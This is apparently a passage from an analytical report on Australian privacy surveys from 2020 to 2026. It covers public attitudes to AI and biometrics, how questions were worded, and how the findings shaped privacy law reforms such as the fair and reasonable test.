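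Recruitment could have pushed the results either way. A more relaxed attitude to technology among panel members would not easily explain all the results, because comfort with biometrics rose while comfort with government AI fell. Comfort rose by 2 to 7 points for seven of the eight one-to-one uses that had a close counterpart in 2020, including everyday banking, which went from 49% to 56%. The eighth, using personal devices, rose from 39% to 55%, but its example had changed from "a smartphone, a fitness tracker" to "unlock phone, fitness data". The 2023 question also included a statement that the purpose was to confirm people's identity, which may have reassured respondents about every item.

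The clearest change was in concern about AI. The share of respondents naming it among the biggest privacy risks rose from 24% to 43%, more than 11 standard errors by the same calculation. ID scanning stayed at 28% and workplace privacy moved only from 17% to 18%, so respondents were not simply choosing more options. The 2023 survey added the words "using my personal information" to the AI item, which probably made the risk seem more relevant in a privacy survey. A real increase is still likely, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the 2023 fieldwork and AI was receiving far more public attention than in early 2020.

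### Monash University's survey as a check

Researchers at Monash University and the Australian National University surveyed 2,006 adults about facial recognition in April and May 2024. They wrote their own questions, so their survey helps show which of the OAIC's findings depend on how the OAIC worded its questions. Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* gives the main results. Government News' *Most support government use of facial recognition* gives the figure for government services, and Information Age's *Australians don’t want to be monitored at work, in shops* gives the figure for police.

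| Use | OAIC, 2023: comfortable with biometrics | Monash, 2024: support facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accessing government services | 56% | 57% |
| Police | 60%, for public safety | About 75%, to identify suspects |
| Marketing to shoppers | 17% to 19% | 15%, for tracking and targeting |
| Verifying age online | 42% | 61% for gambling, 51% for pornography |

The two surveys had similar results for government services and shops, even though one measured comfort with biometrics in general and the other support for facial recognition. The OAIC's warning about one-to-many matching is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for its low marketing figures. Support was higher in the Monash survey where the question named a more specific purpose. Monash asked about identifying a suspect, where the OAIC asked about "public safety", and about age checks to keep children away from gambling, where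 the OAIC gave no reason for the check.

The two surveys differ more on trust. Government News reported that fewer than half of the Monash respondents trusted government departments' use of facial recognition, whereas 57% of the OAIC's respondents considered government agencies trustworthy with biometric information. The OAIC listed border security and police first, which may have reminded respondents of the government uses they liked best.

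The Monash researchers also asked about consent, which the OAIC's questions on biometrics did not cover. They found that 90% of people wanted to know when and where facial recognition was being used on them, and to have the chance to consent. As with the AI safeguards in 2020, respondents could agree without giving anything up, and they did not have to consider how a shop could get consent from everyone who walks in.

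Almost three-quarters of the Monash respondents said they knew little about facial recognition, and only one in twenty felt they knew a lot. According to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use*, 43.5% supported its use and 30.8% opposed it. About a quarter were undecided. People who know little about a technology have less reason to hold a fixed opinion of it, so the purpose and examples given in a question can easily shape their answers.

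## Falk's case for reform from 2023 and what followed

In her foreword to the 2023 survey report, Falk argued that people could not protect their privacy on their own. The OAIC found that 90% of respondents understood why they should protect their personal information, but only 51% understood how. 32% felt in control of their data privacy, and 84% wanted more control and choice. Falk wanted organisations to inform people better and offer them real choices. But half of respondents felt they had to accept whatever a service did with their data, so she concluded organisations' practices also had to be "inherently fair and reasonable".

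Falk had made much the same case in 2020. The 2023 survey gave her more evidence that people felt unable to act, but the 84% figure only loosely supports her conclusion. Someone who wants more control may want a clearer consent form or a right to have data deleted, and the fair and reasonable test provides neither.

When it announced the results, the OAIC advised organisations to ask whether the community would consider their practices fair and reasonable. The law did not yet require them to ask this.

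### Which reforms she cited the survey for

Ten days after the announcement, the OAIC responded to a government discussion paper on whether AI needed new rules. The OAIC (2023) argued that the government should strengthen existing laws, including the Privacy Act, before considering a separate regime for AI. It wanted the fair and reasonable test and a duty on businesses to assess the privacy risks of any high-risk project before starting it. Government agencies already had such a duty.

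Falk referred to the survey again in September, when the government responded to the Privacy Act Review, and on 31 October in a speech to government lawyers, *Australian Government Solicitor FOI and Privacy Law Conference 2023* (2023).

| Occasion | Survey finding cited | Reform it was meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| AI submission, August | 43% named AI among the biggest privacy risks; 54% were uncomfortable with government using it for decisions about them, and 61% with businesses doing so | Stronger safeguards in existing law |
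| AI submission, August | 69% considered strict privacy rules essential before an organisation used AI for decisions | Regulating AI through the Privacy Act |
| AI submission, August | Most wanted to be told about AI and to be able to ask how it made decisions | Clearer notices and a right to an explanation |
| Statement on the government's response, September | 89% wanted more legislation to protect their information | The reforms as a whole |
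| Speech, October | 84% wanted more control, 89% more legislation | The reforms as a whole, especially the fair and reasonable test |

The findings on transparency match the proposed reforms most closely. The 69% who wanted strict privacy rules did not say which law should contain them, so the figure would support a separate AI law equally well. As in 2020 and 2021, Falk did not cite the finding on human review, although it ranked first among the essential conditions in 2023 (73%). The submission also contained no request for a right to human review.

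The 89% figure is the least specific because the question gave no details of the legislation. Respondents also knew little about existing privacy law. Only 2% could name the Privacy Act, and 74% thought small businesses had to comply with it, although most are exempt. Their answers show support for stronger protection in general, but not which reform they would choose.

In the October speech, Falk asked her audience whether it was fair and reasonable to identify strangers in the street with a facial recognition headset, to target advertising at vulnerable people such as children, or to use AI to help decide who gets a job or a loan. The survey had asked about close equivalents of the last two, and most respondents had rejected both.

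Falk didn't always rely on the survey. The Identity Verification Services Bill provided a legal basis for government systems that check people's documents and faces. In the OAIC's *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023* (2023), a submission to a Senate committee, she supported the bill's tight limits on one-to-many matching because such matching affects privacy, and cited no survey figures. The survey would have been awkward evidence for those limits, because the bill allowed one-to-many matching only to protect people with assumed identities, such as undercover officers, while 60% of respondents were comfortable with police using it for public safety. Parliament passed the bill with 38 amendments, according to Biometric Update's *Australian parliament approves ID verification, face biometrics bill with major amendments*. One required facial images to be destroyed soon after they were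 no longer needed.

Another OAIC submission to the Senate, *Digital ID Bill 2023 and the Digital ID Transitional and Consequential Provisions*, addressed digital identity, a government-backed way for people to prove who they are online. It described the bill's privacy protections as critical to building public confidence and encouraging people to use the system.

### What people say and what they do

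One objection to basing law on these surveys is that people often say they value privacy but act as if they don't, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In the 2023 survey, 21% of respondents said they always or often read privacy policies before providing their information. Only 12% regularly changed provider or stopped using a service over privacy concerns, and 10% regularly paid more for better privacy practices.

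People's predictions about their own behaviour may also be unreliable. Among those whose data had not been in a recent breach, 56% said they would stop using an organisation's product after one, compared with 36% of those whose data had been.

The surveys also leave out costs. New privacy duties cost businesses money, and customers may end up with higher prices or fewer free services. Nobody asked respondents how much they would pay for the protections they wanted.

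Falk argued that people accept poor terms because they lack a real choice. The next edition, the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026), has some evidence for this. In it, 69% said they always or often agreed to privacy policies without reading most or all of them. These people were as likely as everyone else to say they had become more concerned about privacy in the past five years (87%). They were more likely than people who read policies at least sometimes to say that consent was rarely or never a real choice (73% compared with 56%).

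That pattern fits Falk's explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who skip the policies might also call consent meaningless to justify skipping them. Her explanation is also weaker where refusing is easy. Few people can do without a bank account, but anyone can decline a supermarket loyalty card. In 2023, only 17% of respondents regularly chose not to join such programs or set up an account when buying something.

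In her October speech, Falk compared the fair and reasonable test to food and building safety standards. The comparison answers part of the objection well. Diners rarely inspect a restaurant's kitchen, but that doesn't mean they don't care about food poisoning. The comparison doesn't address costs, though. Governments normally weigh a safety standard's costs against its benefits, and an attitude survey can't replace that analysis.

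### The government's response and the 2024 Act

In September 2023, the government agreed to 38 of the review's 116 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 and noted the other 10. Agreement in principle meant the government would consult and analyse further before making any law. The fair and reasonable test was among the proposals agreed to in principle, and the OAIC quoted Falk describing the test as "a new keystone of the Australian privacy framework".

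Falk continued to promote the reforms in early 2024, after Kind had taken over as Privacy Commissioner. AMI's *Be worried* (2024), an article for marketers, reports that she warned companies at a Sydney industry forum against complacency about the coming changes, including the test and the extension of the Act to small businesses. Kind also supported the test, saying in a speech that May, the OAIC's *IAPP Sydney KnowledgeNet May 2024* (2024), that it should help stop organisations using consent as "a gateway to problematic privacy practices".

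Parliament passed the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act on 29 November 2024, three months after Falk left office. The Act let people sue over serious invasions of privacy, provided for a children's online privacy code and required organisations to disclose automated decisions. It did not include the fair and reasonable test.

The disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation covered by the Privacy Act uses a computer program and someone's personal information to make a decision that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. It also applies if the program only does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. The organisation's privacy policy must state:

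- the kinds of personal information the programs use
- the kinds of decisions they make on their own
- the kinds of decisions they contribute to in that substantial way

The duty therefore covers partly automated decisions, as Falk had wanted. She had also recommended that organisations explain how much weight each type of information carried, but the duty doesn't require this. In October 2023 she had expected people to gain a right to ask how such decisions are made. The 2024 Act didn't include that right either.

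This duty falls well short of what respondents wanted. In the 2026 survey, 81% considered a right to human review essential before an organisation used AI for a decision that might affect them, and 79% wanted to be told that AI was being used. The duty gives someone refused a loan by software no right to have a person reconsider the application. The bank has to describe such decisions in its privacy policy, but it does not have to tell applicants that software was involved in their own case, and most people say they usually agree to privacy policies without reading them. The duty may be more useful to journalists, researchers and the OAIC, who can compare what organisations disclose with what they do.

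### The fair and reasonable test in the 2026 draft

In 2026 the government published a draft of a second round of changes, the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform*, a briefing for businesses and agencies, explains that the test would replace the Act's existing principles on collecting, using and disclosing personal information. At the time of the briefing, the government was still consulting on the draft and aimed to make the changes law by December 2026.

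The draft has seven factors, none of which would decide the outcome alone. Most resemble those Falk proposed in 2021, such as what a reasonable person would expect, whether the harm is proportionate to the benefits, and the best interests of the child. Transparency is included again, although she had argued for removing it. A new factor, which addresses one of Falk's concerns, is whether the person has genuine choice, free of "take it or leave it" terms.

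Falk had wanted to keep the existing necessity rule alongside the test. The draft instead turns it into considerations to weigh: whether the activity has a clear connection to the organisation's functions, and whether the organisation could manage with less information. The consent rule for sensitive information would remain, with new exceptions. One covers information in publicly available documents, which Thomsons thinks could include social media posts. A company that copied faces from social media, as Clearview did, might not need consent under this exception, but it would still have to pass the fair and reasonable test. In the 2026 survey, 92% said it was not fair and reasonable to scrape data from online platforms, for example by taking photos from social media without people's knowledge.

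The draft omits several changes that Falk had supported. It does not require businesses to assess the privacy risks of high-risk projects, and it keeps the small business exemption, although 80% of respondents in 2026 wanted small businesses to follow the same rules as larger ones. Thomsons' list of the main changes also includes neither a right to human review nor a ban on commercial one-to-many matching.

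### The 2026 survey and how far it can be compared

The Social Research Centre, which replaced Lonergan, surveyed 1,504 adults from its randomly recruited Life in Australia panel between 16 and 30 March 2026. Fourteen answered by telephone and the rest online. The firm ran six focus groups before writing the questionnaire with the OAIC, then tested the questions in eight interviews.

The 2026 sample is better than the 2023 one because it can include people who would never volunteer for a paid commercial panel. It is still not free of bias, since invited people can decline. The new panel makes the 2026 results more trustworthy on their own but harder to compare with earlier ones, because a difference could come from the change of panel rather than a change of opinion. The OAIC describes a check on whether question order affected some new items, but no test in which the old and new panels answered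 the same questions.

The description of AI also changed. Respondents in 2026 read that organisations may use systems from outside companies, such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and may share personal information with those companies. The update is reasonable, but it could have made respondents more worried before they answered.

### AI in the 2026 survey

The share of respondents naming AI among their biggest privacy risks rose from 43% to 69%. The shares for every other risk on the list also rose. Based on the sum of the percentages, the average respondent picked about 9.5 of the 16 risks, up from 7.1 in 2023. The average increase per risk was 15 percentage points, so AI's 26-point rise probably reflects growing concern about AI in particular, but only in part.

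The OAIC again reported that 96% wanted some conditions before organisations used AI for decisions that might affect them. Support rose for all eight conditions on both lists, including human review (from 73% to 81%). The largest increase, from 56% to 70%, was for checking the AI's accuracy, but the 2026 version no longer required a third party to do it.

In 2026, 91% said it was not fair and reasonable to use AI and personal information to make decisions that significantly affect someone, up from 70% in 2023. Part of the difference comes from the 10% who answered "don't know" in 2023. Leaving them out raises the 2023 figure to 79%, so opposition still grew by at least 12 points. The same adjustment reduces the increases for six other practices, such as selling personal information, to between about 2 and 5 points. The growth in opposition to AI decisions therefore stands out even if the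 new panel is warier in general.

Some of the 91% who called significant AI decisions unfair still found particular uses acceptable. Elsewhere in the survey, 25% accepted the use of AI for automated eligibility or risk decisions, such as approving loans. The two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents must have given both answers. Respondents judged fairness in the first question and rated acceptability on a five-point scale in the second. Acceptance was much higher for detecting fraud (64%).

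Falk's successors have continued to use the survey as she did, but sometimes draw conclusions it doesn't support. In a speech, *PAW 2026 IAPP keynote* (2026), the OAIC compared two findings on training AI models. In a 2025 survey for the competition regulator, 83% agreed that companies should seek consent before using people's data to train AI models. In the OAIC's 2026 survey, 93% said the practice was not fair and reasonable. The OAIC concluded that concern had intensified, but the questions are too different to show that, because one was about consent and the other did not mention it.

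### Facial recognition and other biometrics in 2026

| One-to-many use | Comfortable, 2023 | Comfortable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal police, for public safety | 60% | 57% |
| Gambling venue identifying people who have excluded themselves | 45% | 50% |
| Licensed venue excluding patrons for past behaviour | 46% | 47% |
| Store excluding customers for past behaviour | 40% | 39% |
| Store recognising customers to recommend products | 19% | 11% |
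| Shopping centre targeting advertisements | 17% | 9% |

With samples of this size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 3.6 points for percentages near 50%, so the results for police, licensed venues and excluding shoppers show no clear change. Comfort with both marketing uses fell by much more than chance would explain. When asked about uses of AI, 37% of respondents found facial recognition or biometric identification acceptable. The share who named facial recognition among their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% to 45%.

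Comfort with one-to-one matching held steady for government services (56%) and banking (55%), but fell from 36% to 27% for services from a business and from 42% to 33% for verifying age online. Trust in businesses to handle biometric information fell from 24% to 13%, while trust in government agencies, police and border security barely changed. Discomfort with using biometric analysis to estimate traits such as age or ethnicity rose from 38% to 51%.

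People may have lost confidence in businesses over those three years. But the change of panel could also have produced this pattern, if members of the old commercial panel were more relaxed than randomly selected people about businesses but not about the police.

Opinion on shops excluding customers remained almost evenly split, with 39% comfortable and 35% uncomfortable. The hardware chain Bunnings had used facial recognition for a similar purpose, checking everyone who entered certain stores against a database of people it considered a risk. Falk opened an investigation in July 2022, and in November 2024 Kind announced her ruling that Bunnings had breached the Act by collecting customers' biometric information without consent and telling them too little about it. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the finding on consent, accepting that Bunnings could rely on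 an exception because of serious crime and violence in its stores, but agreed that the company had not properly informed customers. Unlike the tribunal, survey respondents had no evidence of how serious the threat was and knew only that the shop was acting on "past behaviour".
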